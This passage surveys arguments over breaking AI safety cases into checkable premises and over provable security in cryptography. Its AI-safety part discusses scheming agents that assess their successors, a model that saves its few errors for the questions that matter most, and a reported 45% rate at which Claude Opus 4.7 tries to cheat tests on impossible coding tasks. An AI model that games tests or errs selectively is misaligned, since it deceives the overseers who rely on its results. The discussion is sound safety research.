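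The parts may be less separate than the agenda claims. The team admitted that many of its problems were "not concrete enough to work on yet". The reader who welcomed the subproblems also worried about one of them, which asks for debate rules that withstand systematic human error. If the model of human error is detailed enough, the reader asked, "what error isn't systematic?" The notion of systematic error can grow until it covers the whole alignment problem, which the team set out to divide, and then nobody can define it before applying it.

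Some of the team's members have since chosen to work much more closely together. In June 2026 Pfau, Geoffrey Irving (the Institute's chief scientist) and others announced a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They argue that science moves fastest when talented people talk regularly in the same building. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives within a few years, they will have time for very few exchanges. Their main example is debate, where a proof that the game's stable outcomes are honest is useless if real training never reaches those outcomes, so experts on debate and experts on training need to keep adjusting to each other's results.

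Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* followed in July. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is roughly four times what the Alignment Project had for all its grantees, and most of it will pay for work in one organisation, with a small part for grants to others. The founders still plan to divide the work among separate research groups, and they want partial success in one area to fill gaps in another. But they evidently think somebody has to keep redrawing the boundaries between the parts.

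### What counts as a step

A written list of premises allows four kinds of progress that an outsider can check. Someone can prove a premise, replace it with a weaker one that still supports the conclusion, show that it is false, or redesign the system so that the argument no longer needs it. Coral's hash, for example, removed the need to assume that nobody can read the password file.

If a claim follows from four premises that are each 95% likely, the claim is at least 80% likely. Proving one premise raises that minimum to 85%. Changing the design so that one premise is no longer needed does the same, provided that the new design adds no premise of its own. Weakening one premise until it is 99% likely raises the minimum to 84%. Refuting one lowers the minimum to zero, but this is progress too, because the 80% was never justified and people now know where the argument fails.

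A member of the Institute's team gave an example of weakening an assumption when answering the reader who worried about systematic error. Debate relies on people to answer small questions, and a simple assumption would be that their mistakes are unbiased. The proposed replacement is that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of the questions. The debate's rules then have to detect whether errors on some set of questions that size could reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if so.

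Suppose that people answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and that up to 1% of the answers, or ten, are wrong. If the final answer follows the majority and 600 answers are yes, ten mistakes cannot reverse it. But if the final answer is yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, a single mistake can reverse it, so a yes is always reported as uncertain. The weaker premise is easier to believe but yields fewer definite answers in long chains of reasoning. The team member acknowledged that it is still a big assumption about people.

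The number of premises is a poor measure of progress. Coral says that two true assumptions are better than one false one, and a longer list can give a better guarantee if its premises are more certain. An author can shorten a list by leaving out a premise the argument still needs, which hides the risk without reducing it. A list can also grow because someone understands the argument better. Suppose a reviewer notices that a safety case needs an exploration guarantee but does not list one. The guaranteed minimum falls when the author adds this premise because the earlier figure was too high, although the system is as safe as before.

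Improving a theorem may reduce the danger very little. The Institute's agenda notes that guarantees from learning theory usually allow errors in a small fraction of cases and treat those errors as random. Suppose a model gives ten million answers a year and errs once in a million. If its ten errors are random, they will probably concern nothing important, but a model that could choose when to err might save all ten for the questions that mattered most. A theorem that guaranteed a tenfold lower error rate would still allow one error a year. The agenda suggests averaging over many answers so that no single one decides anything, but concedes that this does not fully solve the problem when one dishonest answer could do serious harm.

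### Parts that are no easier to judge

All three arguments for writing premises down assume that people can judge a premise better than they can judge the original claim. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues doubt that this is always true in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They worked at the Institute when they wrote it, and Buhl and Pfau had also worked on the debate safety case.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents, with human colleagues, studies the next generation and estimates the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help study their own successors. Even assuming that the agents do not sabotage anything, Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong, because the work depends on judgements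 that have no clear test and that people tend to get wrong.

One such judgement is how much researchers can learn about the next generation of agents from an experiment on a "model organism", a model that they have deliberately made misaligned. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. The paper argues that dividing the assessment into parts helps as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. It considers whether they can do so for alignment research an open question.

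This also applies to the Institute's plan. Giving a hole to an outside expert helps only if someone can tell whether the expert has filled it. When the hole is mathematical, other mathematicians can usually check the proof. But a hole such as "this experiment is representative of future systems" may be about as hard to judge as the original claim.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that individually correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. They imagine ten papers that all give evidence that a new agent is not scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of missing a schemer. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten miss it would be about six in a million. But if there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten would miss it, the total chance rises to slightly over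 10%, even though each paper is sound by its own standards.

Checking an argument's premises in pairs can miss a dependence among them. Suppose one premise is true when a first coin lands heads, another when a second coin lands heads, and a third when the two coins land differently. Each is 50% likely and any two are independent. Someone who checked every pair and assumed that all three were independent would calculate a one-in-eight chance that all are true, when in fact they can never all be true.

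A reduction avoids some of this trouble. The minimum from adding up the doubts about each premise holds however the premises are connected, and in the coin example it is correctly zero. Debate, as noted in the paper, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so combining the answers is straightforward. But the probability people assign to each premise has to come from evidence, and stating the premises exactly does not prevent ten papers in support of one premise from sharing a mistake in the way the paper describes.

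The paper argues that AI agents will make these errors harder to catch. Training rewards them for work people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss. The agents share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more papers than reviewers can read carefully. They may also make mistakes that no person would make. A human researcher is unlikely to name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested, but an AI agent might. Bowkis and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of a mistaken assessment may be the deployment of a dangerous system.

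One of the paper's proposals is to have an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies, which are scored by how well a separate agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then check those few studies properly, and there would be fewer hidden connections among them.

### Conjectures that machines can settle

In 2026 AI systems began to settle mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Resolution's founders cite the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n, but this turned out to be false. The founders also mention successes on other Erdős problems, where people developed an automated method and then left it to run on a large set of well-defined questions.

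This strengthens the case for premises that researchers can state mathematically. An AI system can search continuously for a proof or a counterexample, and people can check what it finds without trusting the system. The founders of Resolution argue that theory therefore has more sources of "ground truth" than research that tries to raise a score on an experimental measure, and that it gives a better way to decide which automated research to pursue. They still want experiments alongside the proofs. They admit that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will leave some doubt about the real system.

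AI systems have so far been much less help in deciding what to prove. The founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that AI systems lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing. This matters in alignment because a machine could correctly prove a precise statement about honesty, but the safety case would still have a gap if the definition left out the kind of dishonesty people were worried about.

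Quick results on mathematical premises may also draw researchers and money away from other premises, though nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening. The Institute had already complained in its agenda that people favour problems with theoretical appeal, and AI systems that can solve some of these problems make them more attractive still. Suppose a safety case has four premises. Two are mathematical, one is a claim about how training behaves, which is 95% likely to be true, and one is a claim about human judgement, which is 80% likely to be true. If machines prove both mathematical premises, the safety case guarantees that its conclusion is at least 75% likely. Further theorems will not raise that figure unless they bear on the other two premises.

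## The dispute over provable security in cryptography

Cryptographers have been deriving security from stated assumptions for almost fifty years, and for about half of that time they have argued over what the derivations are worth. *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, 2004) began the best-known of these arguments. Koblitz is a number theorist who co-invented elliptic curve cryptography in 1985. He and Menezes examined several typical security proofs for a general mathematical audience. Some of the conclusions agreed with common sense, but they saw convincing informal reasons to reject others. They decided that theorems and proofs in the mathematician's style were "of limited relevance" to cryptography and often led to confusing papers.

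Many cryptographers disliked the paper. The *Journal of Cryptology* printed it in 2007 with an *Editor's Note* (2007) that put it in a new category, "position papers", and mentioned that some in the field thought it unsuitable for the journal. Koblitz (2007) took his complaints to the American Mathematical Society's magazine in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*, and prominent theorists sent angry replies. In *The Koblitz Controversy*, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz (2007) rejected Koblitz's conclusions and tone, and complained that he never saw anyone invited to present the other side, though he still thought the earlier papers contained some valid points.

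Criticism continued for more than another decade. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into an exact description of the scheme, a definition of what attackers want and can do, a list of assumptions, and the derivation. They give examples of failure in each, including attacks that the definition left out. The criticisms that matter most to anyone borrowing the method are that cryptographers invent assumptions to suit the scheme, that many derivations lose too much security to guarantee anything at practical parameter sizes, and that the word "proof" misleads the people who rely on it.

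### Assumptions made to measure

Rabin could rely on the difficulty of factoring, which mathematicians had long studied. According to Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, newcomers naturally expect all security proofs to use a few problems of this kind, but instead find "a menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems." In the worst cases, the assumption is little more than a restatement of the attacker's task, and the proof is close to a tautology.

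Their main example is a signature scheme from *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues, 2007). When a message crosses a network, several parties along the route may each have to sign something, and ordinary signatures accumulate. The new scheme let each party add to a single short signature of fixed length, even if everybody signed a different message.

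To prove the scheme secure, its designers assumed that a new problem, "modified LRSW", was hard. The problem is interactive. A solver may first ask for answers to questions of its choosing and must then produce a new answer by itself. A forger does much the same with signatures. As evidence for this assumption, they offered a proof that no fast method exists for a solver that treats the underlying mathematical group as "generic". Such a solver can combine the group's elements but cannot exploit how a computer represents them.

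A much simpler, made-up problem shows how an interactive assumption can fail. Somebody picks two secret numbers a and b below 101. A solver may send any number m and receives a + bm, reduced modulo 101. It must then give the right answer for an m that it has not sent. Suppose it sends 1 and gets 22, then sends 2 and gets 27. Subtracting gives b = 5, so a is 17 and the answer for 10 is 67. The solver needs two answers because one is not enough to determine both secrets.

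The real problem was more elaborate, but it also had a shortcut. In *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009) solved it with a method whose running time does not grow with the size of the numbers, so longer keys would not have helped. They also showed that anyone could forge signatures on any message. Koblitz and Menezes printed the attack in full because it needs only a few equations.

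Even experts had trouble saying what had gone wrong. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton at first attributed the failure to an attack that used features of the group which the generic proof had ignored. Adam O'Neill, one of the scheme's designers, pointed out in the comments that the attack also works in generic groups and that the proof that the problem was hard contained a mistake. Koblitz and Menezes later corrected their own account, in which they had confused the scheme with another one from the same paper.

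The designers repaired the assumption, the scheme and the proof. Gerbush, Lewko, O'Neill and colleagues then proved a close variant secure from non-interactive assumptions. Moti Yung, who had helped to break the original, called the episode "the usual development of cryptographic research" and resented its use against the field. In his view, provable security shifts the difficult work of codebreakers to scrutinising designs and proofs, which is a normal division of labour.

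The proof would not have protected anyone who deployed the scheme in 2007, because the assumption and the scheme were broken together. Researchers benefited more. Outsiders could refute the assumption within two years because it had been written down, and the later variant rests on premises that are easier to evaluate. But a research field can safely learn this way only if somebody finds the mistake before an attacker uses it.

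Koblitz and Menezes list eleven cases in which new problems turned out to be easier than their inventors hoped, or in which their difficulty was hard to judge. In one, designers claimed that breaking their encryption would take about 2⁸⁰ operations, but attackers recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one choice of sizes and 30 minutes for another. In 2013, cryptographers found a way to build approximate multilinear maps, a tool expected to make many new kinds of protocol possible. They proposed four variants of the hardness assumption behind it, and others showed that all four were false.

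The critics also explain that a bad assumption may survive because mathematicians have little reason to attack it. If someone spends a year solving a problem invented for one proof, and the reduction runs in only one direction, the scheme may still stand. Its promoters can then quickly publish another proof from a slightly different problem, and nobody will care about the solution. Koblitz and Menezes therefore prefer problems that are equivalent to breaking the scheme, as factoring is for Rabin's. An assumption's survival is good evidence for it only if capable people had a reason to try to refute it.

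### What a loose proof guarantees

A proof from a well-studied assumption can still be worth little at the key sizes people use. A reduction turns a successful attacker into a solver of the hard problem, and the solver may be far slower than the attacker. If the attacker takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, a fair measure of its cost is T/ε. If the solver takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, its cost is T′/ε′. The factor lost is

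L = (T′/ε′) ÷ (T/ε),

and so

cost of breaking the scheme ≥ cost of the hard problem ÷ L.

A reduction is tight if L is small. For Rabin's reduction, L is only about two, because a program that succeeds once in a thousand runs yields the factors after about two thousand runs.

Cryptographers knew about the problem well before 2004. In *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, Bellare and Rogaway (1996) designed signature schemes with tight proofs because their proof for a simpler 1993 scheme, full-domain hash (FDH), was loose. In the RSA version of FDH, anyone can raise a number to a fixed power e modulo N, but only the owner of the key can easily find e-th roots. To sign a message, the owner hashes it to a number below N and publishes the e-th root of the hash. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and comparing the result with the hash.

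The proof shows how to use a forger to find the e-th root of a given number y. It treats the hash function as a random oracle, a black box that returns an independent random number for each new message, so the solver can answer the forger's hash queries itself. For most messages, the solver picks a random x and returns xᵉ, which looks random to the forger. Because the solver knows the root of that number, it can also supply a signature if the forger asks for one. For a single message it returns y itself, and if the forger signs that message, the signature is the root of y.

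The solver has to guess in advance which message the forger will choose, so L is roughly the number of hashes the forger computes. Forgers can hash messages on their own machines, and it is reasonable to assume that a well-funded forger can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes.

Jean-Sébastien Coron later improved the proof by giving many messages the hash y·xᵉ. Dividing a forged signature on any of these messages by x gives the root of y. The solver cannot sign them, so it must limit how many it uses. If the forger asks for q signatures and the solver gives one message in q + 1 such a hash, the solver has about a 37% chance of never being asked to sign one of them. The chance that the forgery is on one of them is 1 in q + 1, so L is about 2.7q. Only the owner issues signatures, and 2³⁰, about a billion, is a generous allowance for q.

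Suppose that finding roots costs 2¹¹² operations, roughly what cryptographers expect for a 2,048-bit N, and that the attacker has a million computers doing a billion operations a second each. Ignoring Coron's factor of 2.7, the guarantees are:

| Proof | L | Forgery costs at least | Time for this attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfectly tight one | 1 | 2¹¹² | about 165 billion years |
| Coron's | 2³⁰ | 2⁸² | about 153 years |
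| Bellare and Rogaway's of 1993 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁵² | about 4.5 seconds |

Nobody knows how to forge such a signature much faster than by finding the roots directly. The table shows only what the proofs rule out, and the 1993 proof rules out almost nothing at this size. For that proof to guarantee that forgery takes at least 2¹¹² operations, the owner would need an N whose roots take 2¹⁷² operations to find, which would make signing much slower. Koblitz and Menezes complain that standards bodies generally choose key sizes without allowing for this loss.

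A small change to FDH removes nearly all of this loss. The signer attaches one random bit to each message before hashing, and always uses the same bit for the same message. In the proof, the solver arranges to know the root for one value of the bit, so it can sign every message the forger asks about. It learns the root of y from a forgery that uses the other value. The forger cannot tell which bit the solver would have used for a new message, so half of its forgeries help the solver, and L falls to about 2. This raises the guarantee from 2⁸² to 2¹¹¹, a factor of half a billion. The critics did not believe that the bit made the scheme any safer, and wrote that it is sometimes foolish to choose between versions of a system by asking which has the tighter proof.

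In 2002 Coron proved that nobody could reduce the loss for the original scheme, Full Domain Hash (FDH), below the number of signatures. Ten years later, two other cryptographers found that this did not apply to RSA as people use it, and they gave a tight proof from a stronger assumption. A user of FDH can therefore choose between a loose guarantee from a familiar assumption and a tight guarantee from a less certain one.

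Sometimes the loss reflects a real weakness. The designers of the MQDSS signature scheme had a proof that applied only in the limit of large sizes, and they chose actual sizes based on the best known attacks. They aimed for 2¹²⁸ operations, but in 2019 two researchers described a forgery that takes 2⁹⁵, which does not contradict the proof. Other researchers interpreted a result about a generator of random-looking bits as justifying the extraction of 9 bits per step with a 768-bit modulus. With actual numbers filled in, one version of the result covered only attackers whose running time was less than a large negative number, so it covered none. For the lattice schemes now used to protect against quantum computers, the critics cite an analysis in which one step of the argument loses a factor of 2⁵⁰⁴.

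### The word "proof"

Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron. People outside the field learned in school that a proved theorem is certain, and they think only specialists can read proofs. They may therefore neither question nor study a scheme that has been proved secure. Koblitz and Menezes would prefer the word "argument", because educated people expect to be able to follow an argument and disagree with it.

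Even specialists often fail to check the proofs. The retrospective lists ten notable proofs with errors. All were for protocols of practical importance, and seven appeared at the field's two leading conferences. A mistake in the proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. OCB2, an encryption method published in 2004, became an international standard in 2009, and researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018. The critics blame conference deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read. The field's main online archive received fewer than four new papers a week in 2002 and 24 a week in 2018. The critics argue that cryptographers cannot consistently treat proofs as essential and the errors in them as minor.

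An author can also draw the wrong number from a correct theorem. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a new proof for HMAC, a common way of checking that a message came from somebody who holds a secret key. He concluded that a close relative of HMAC, built on the hash function MD5, was safe for up to about 2⁴⁴ queries. His derivation used an algorithm with a built-in hint, a pair of messages that exists but that nobody could feasibly find. The proof's assumption therefore had to hold against algorithms with hints, but Bellare had judged it only against ordinary ones. Simple attacks with hints do better, and when Koblitz and Menezes redid the calculation in 2012, the guarantee fell to at most 2²² queries, about four million. Bellare replied that his framework inherently allows such hints and that he had expected readers to know this.

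In this case the theorem's premise was stronger than the one anyone had evidence for, although both had the same name. The same mistake can occur in safety cases for AI. For example, a proof may need a property to hold for every possible input, while the experiments cited to support it measured the property on average.

### Goldreich's answer

Oded Goldreich, a theorist at the Weizmann Institute, had written a two-volume textbook of the kind the critics were attacking. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), he called their claims "utterly wrong" and compared them unfavorably to postmodernists. Despite the insults, he makes a careful case for reductions.

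Goldreich argues that most sciences study normal behaviour, but an attacker usually harms a system through behaviour its designer did not expect. The designer's intuition is a poor guide because the attacker acts later and can look for whatever the designer overlooked. He therefore thinks designers may make assumptions about what an attacker can compute, but not about which strategy the attacker will use. A reduction covers every strategy within the stated definition, including those nobody has imagined. For this reason, he thinks rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline.

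Goldreich then considers what he calls the devil's argument, that if cryptographers have to assume something anyway, they might as well assume that the system is secure. He answers that people can judge a simple assumption better than a complicated one. A system's specification may be so complicated that nobody can tell by looking whether any system could meet it.

Goldreich's example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Such a proof could convince a sceptic that a certain map can be coloured with three colours, so that no neighbouring regions match, without revealing anything about the colouring. When cryptographers first defined these proofs, they wondered whether any hard problem had one, because the two requirements seem to conflict. Then researchers showed that they exist for hard problems if one-way functions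 exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most people find that assumption natural, since multiplying two large primes seems to be an example. Twenty years later, he wrote, the reduction was still the only reason to believe in zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems, and untrained intuition still suggested that they could not exist.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks moving a difficulty never helps. The reduction did for zero-knowledge proofs what Rabin's did for his signatures, and in this case people had also had good reason to doubt the claim. But the answer does little to justify modified LRSW, which was neither simple nor familiar. Goldreich did not defend assumptions of that sort, and he was uneasy even about the much more popular decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, because it is less simple than an older, related assumption and therefore harder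 to evaluate.

Goldreich was harshest about the critics' use of intuition. In his account, they take a scheme with a proof, make a change they consider insignificant, sometimes as small as leaving out a single bit, and insist that the changed scheme must be secure because the original is. But the known proof depends on that bit, and without the proof nobody understands why the scheme is secure. The critics could conjecture that the changed scheme is secure, but Goldreich objects when they base their confidence on a proof they otherwise dismiss.

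He is right about the logic, since a guarantee for one scheme does not carry over to another. But the critics' hunch about the bit has been correct so far, and engineers often have to choose a scheme before anyone has a proof for it.

Goldreich thinks the errors are a reason to apply the method more carefully. He says that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but he gives no figures. The critics list only failures. Neither side compares the failure rates of schemes with and without proofs, though that comparison would tell users more than any list of examples.

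### A formula true of every system

Goldreich also thinks the critics blame proofs for faults in the definitions. Suppose somebody defines encryption as secure when an attacker cannot find the key. A "cipher" that ignores its key and sends every message unchanged satisfies this definition. If the definition instead requires that an attacker cannot recover the whole message, a cipher that scrambles only the second half will pass. Cryptographers built schemes and proved that they met similarly weak definitions, and attackers broke the schemes. The proofs were correct, so Goldreich was amazed that people blamed them.

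Lipton gives an extreme example of this from a security workshop he attended in the summer of 1976. Gerry Popek described a large, well-funded project to prove that the kernel of an operating system, its innermost part, was secure. He wrote a fairly simple formula on the blackboard and explained that if a certain function f satisfied it, the system could not leak information. The function came from thousands of lines of code, and his team hoped to finish the proof in two years.

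Lipton asked Popek whether he would like a proof that day. People looked puzzled, so Lipton went to the board and proved the formula from set theory alone. Every function satisfies it, including one describing a system that leaks everything. Popek was not embarrassed and said his team would have to find another formula.

A made-up example shows how a security formula can be true of every program. Let f turn a computer's secret data into what appears on the screen, and call the computer secure if, whenever two screens differ, the secrets behind them differ too. Every function meets this condition, because a function cannot give two results for the same input, so even a program that prints the password counts as secure. Lipton's proof took more work, which may be why the problem was not noticed when the real formula was written.

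If Lipton had not been there, Popek's team might have spent two years proving a true but meaningless statement about their code, and each finished piece would have looked like progress. Goldreich can fairly say that this was misuse, since the team had failed to define security, but knowing whose fault it was would not have helped the system's users. A proof checker would not have helped either, because the theorem was true. A simple precaution is to check whether a system that everyone knows to be bad satisfies the definition.

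Another of Lipton's stories ends better. In 1979 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the inventors of RSA, described a way for two people to play poker at a distance without a trusted dealer. Each player encrypts the cards, represented as numbers, by raising them to a secret odd power modulo a prime q. Lipton noticed that this never changes whether a number is a square modulo q. With q = 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4. The fifth power of 2 leaves remainder 4, which is also a square, while the fifth power of 3 leaves 5, and neither 3 nor 5 is a square. An encrypted card therefore reveals one bit about the original, which was enough for the dealer to control who got the aces. Rivest quickly mailed back a repair, but it still let the other player see a few bits of the dealer's hand.

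Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali then found a protocol that avoided the leak. They later told Lipton that his attack had strongly influenced their idea of semantic security, the requirement that an encrypted message reveal no partial information about the original. That definition is now standard. Lipton regrets not looking for a provably secure protocol himself.

He disagrees with Koblitz overall but thinks Koblitz raises serious points, and he regards the definition of the allowed attacks as the weakest part of most proofs. He also thinks mathematicians trust a theorem partly because others teach it, use it and find new proofs of it. Many theorems about particular cryptographic protocols never get that attention.

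### What the two sides came to share

Despite the anger, the two sides agree on a good deal. Goldreich also thinks the term "provable security" is inappropriate and may confuse people, because "provable" adds nothing to a claim that is already established. He regrets that theorists neglect how much a reduction loses, and blames their habit of treating all polynomial running times alike. Koblitz and Menezes say that they are "not opposed to proofs in cryptography" and object to the hype around them. They credit proofs with forcing designers to be precise and with ruling out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the assumptions and on whatever the proof leaves out. A failed attempt at a proof can also point to a real weakness in the design. Katz, in a comment under Lipton's post, called proofs "an essential first step", and the critics' later writing comes close to agreeing.

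They still disagree about random oracles, but here Goldreich is the skeptic. The FDH proofs assume that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random black box, and no real hash function does. Goldreich and two colleagues had devised protocols that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every actual hash function. He thinks the model is a useful sanity check that people have mistaken for evidence of security, and he wants to abolish it. He compares it to the bronze serpent that Moses made on God's instructions and King Hezekiah later had smashed because people had begun to worship it. The critics distrust many other assumptions but accept this one. They point out that in more than two decades every counterexample has been a contrived protocol that breaks obvious rules of good design. Cryptographers who avoided random oracles often had to adopt stranger assumptions,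 and some of the resulting schemes were easier to attack through hardware faults.

Goldreich and the critics disagree because they give different weight to an artificial counterexample. Goldreich thinks it shows that the inference from the model to the real world is invalid, and that an attacker may one day find a natural case. He notes that people once considered unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker can have messages of its own choosing decrypted, to be contrived, until such attacks harmed real systems. The critics think a long search that turns up only artificial failures is a kind of evidence for security. Neither view follows from a theorem, so each side has to defend its view by judgement, and the critics think this is true of security in general. Goldreich accepts the use of intuition to choose axioms and questions, but not to fill a gap in a derivation.

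## How cryptographers judge an assumption

Goldreich and his critics both leave the choice of axioms to judgement. Other cryptographers have tried to give that judgement some rules by comparing assumptions on properties that an outsider can check. In their view, the relocation objection and the praise for stated premises are both too general. A reduction to a good assumption achieves something, but a reduction to a bad one may achieve nothing, even though the two proofs can look alike.

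### Exposing a false assumption

Naor pointed out that a security proof gives users little guidance if it rests on an assumption that would be hard to disprove if it were false. In 2003 he proposed sorting assumptions by how hard it would be to expose a false one through a public challenge. Someone would publish a short puzzle that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, and other people should be able to check the solution quickly.

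The assumption that factoring is hard belongs to Naor's best class, "efficiently falsifiable", but publishing one large number to factor is not enough to put it there. A method that factors only two products in a million would reveal a serious weakness, yet it would almost certainly fail on a single published number. A list of a million numbers would catch it but would be very long. Naor's solution is to publish a short mathematical rule that only a few million of the possible products satisfy, and to accept the factors of any one of them. The solver can list the numbers that satisfy the rule and try the method on each. Guessing pairs of primes until a product satisfies the rule would not work, because there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ products of two 1,024-bit primes. The checker only has to test two numbers for primality, multiply them and apply the rule.

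The RSA assumption is that nobody can feasibly find e-th roots modulo N without the key. It is one level down, in the class Naor calls "falsifiable". A root, unlike a pair of factors, does not show that N was the right kind of number, so the challenger has to construct every N from primes in advance. To catch a weakness that affects two numbers in a million, the challenger needs a list of about a million numbers.

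Naor calls the next level "somewhat falsifiable". In his example, an attacker may collect many pairs of numbers whose e-th powers differ by a fixed amount, choosing one number in each pair, and must then find a new pair. Because the attacker makes choices along the way, the challenger can't publish the puzzle in advance and has to run the attacker's program, answer its requests and see whether it wins. This level also includes the claims that a signature scheme resists a forger who can request signatures and that a block cipher such as AES, the standard method for encrypting bulk data, is secure.

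Naor could not place some assumptions in any class, including one called "knowledge of exponent". In a toy version, all numbers are remainders modulo 23. Somebody publishes 2 and 8, where 8 is a secret power of 2. The task is to produce a pair of numbers that are 2 and 8 raised to the same power. Choosing the power 4 gives 16 and 2, since 8⁴ is 4,096, which leaves remainder 2. The assumption is that choosing a power first is the only way to do it. Formally, for every program that outputs such pairs, there is another that outputs the same pairs along with the power. If a critic produces a program that seems to find pairs without choosing a power first, a defender can reply that the companion program exists and nobody has found it yet.

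Naor considers a security proof interesting when the system's security would be hard to refute directly but the underlying assumption would be easy to refute. The proof for Rabin's signatures meets this standard, since their unforgeability is somewhat falsifiable and the hardness of factoring is efficiently falsifiable. The gap is wider in Goldreich's favourite example. Naor could not place the claim that a proof system is zero-knowledge in any of his classes of falsifiability, but the claim that a given function is one-way is falsifiable. In both cases the reduction moved the difficulty, as critics of reductions say, but to an assumption where a mistake is easier to demonstrate.

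Naor's classes ignore how long people have tried to break an assumption, which he admits is a major reason for adopting one. People trust AES, for example, because cryptographers have spent decades trying to break it. In 2003 such ciphers were several orders of magnitude faster than anything built on factoring, but they offered no assumption simpler than "this cipher is secure". Naor considered finding a fast cipher with a short public challenge the most important open problem his classes raised. He also asked for falsifiable assumptions about the abilities of human users, and for security proofs that rest on them.

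### Assumptions tied to a scheme

An assumption can be falsifiable and still have no evidence behind it. For example, under Naor's classification, the assumption that a public-key scheme encrypting one bit at a time is secure against eavesdroppers is falsifiable. Someone who invents such a scheme could assume it is secure and publish a challenge that nobody has yet tried to solve.

Goldwasser and Kalai wanted a stricter standard. They had seen a sharp increase in new assumptions that were complex to define and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that used them, and they feared this would harm the field's credibility. They argue that assumptions should be independent of the constructions they support, and they recommend "complexity assumptions", which take one of two forms. In the search form, a fixed procedure generates a random problem, another checks proposed solutions, and the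 assumption is that no efficient algorithm finds a solution with more than a negligible chance. The assumption that factoring is hard has this form. In the decision form, two fixed procedures generate random objects, and the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given object. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption fits neither form, and neither do assumptions about problems in which the solver may ask questions, such as the modified LRSW problem behind the broken signature scheme of 2007.

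A designer could satisfy the wording of this rule by copying the attacker's task into the assumption and deleting the scheme's name. An assumption's history is harder to fake. If other people stated the assumption years earlier for a different purpose, they cannot have tailored it to the new scheme.

Goldreich (2013), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, made a simpler demand, that authors never write "We have primitive P" but "We have primitive P, assuming A". Complexity theorists already do this and pay close attention to how their assumptions differ. He pictured the field as a network of implications between assumptions and tools, in which a tool can itself serve as an assumption. If assumption A implies tool T, and T implies some result, he would rather read that the result follows from T than that it follows from A. His advice was meant for theory. An engineer who needs a scheme now also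 has to consider cost, key sizes and the price of computing, and may therefore rank the assumptions differently.

### Trust in several assumptions at once

In *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, Barak (2017) attributes the success of reductions to the fact that they made the security of a great many constructions depend on a few simple, widely studied problems. By his rough count, fewer than 30 of the nearly 800 pages in Goldreich's two-volume textbook deal with concrete assumptions.

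Barak also shows that some of these assumptions have little support. He imagines a mathematician who found fast ways to factor and to compute discrete logarithms (the reverse of raising a number to a power) in December 1977, a few months after *Scientific American* described RSA. People might have concluded that public-key cryptography was impossible and distrusted every later proposal. Barak sees no strong evidence that either problem is hard for ordinary computers, and a large quantum computer would solve both. Nearly all widely used public-key systems depend on one of two families of problems, one containing factoring and discrete logarithms and the other concerning lattices and error-correcting codes. One-way functions are in a better position because cryptographers have many unrelated candidates and can replace one that fails.

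Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, describes how one discovery could damage trust in several assumptions. Jenny, a genius, finds a fast way to factor. She announces that she can solve either factoring or a certain lattice problem, and proves it without revealing which. If people had thought that the chance of each problem being solved was δ₁ and δ₂, then

P(problem 1 is solved, given the announcement) ≥ δ₁ / (δ₁ + δ₂).

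If both chances were 1%, each is now at least 50%. The expected loss on data worth a million dollars rises from $10,000 to at least $500,000, even if the lattice problem protecting the data is as hard as ever. Naming ten equally trusted problems would lower the minimum to 10% each.

This does real harm to signatures. If Bob has signed a contract using the lattice scheme, he can now claim that somebody forged his signature, and a judge who doesn't know which problem Jenny solved cannot rule that out. The security proof is still correct, but the contract also depended on other people believing the assumption.

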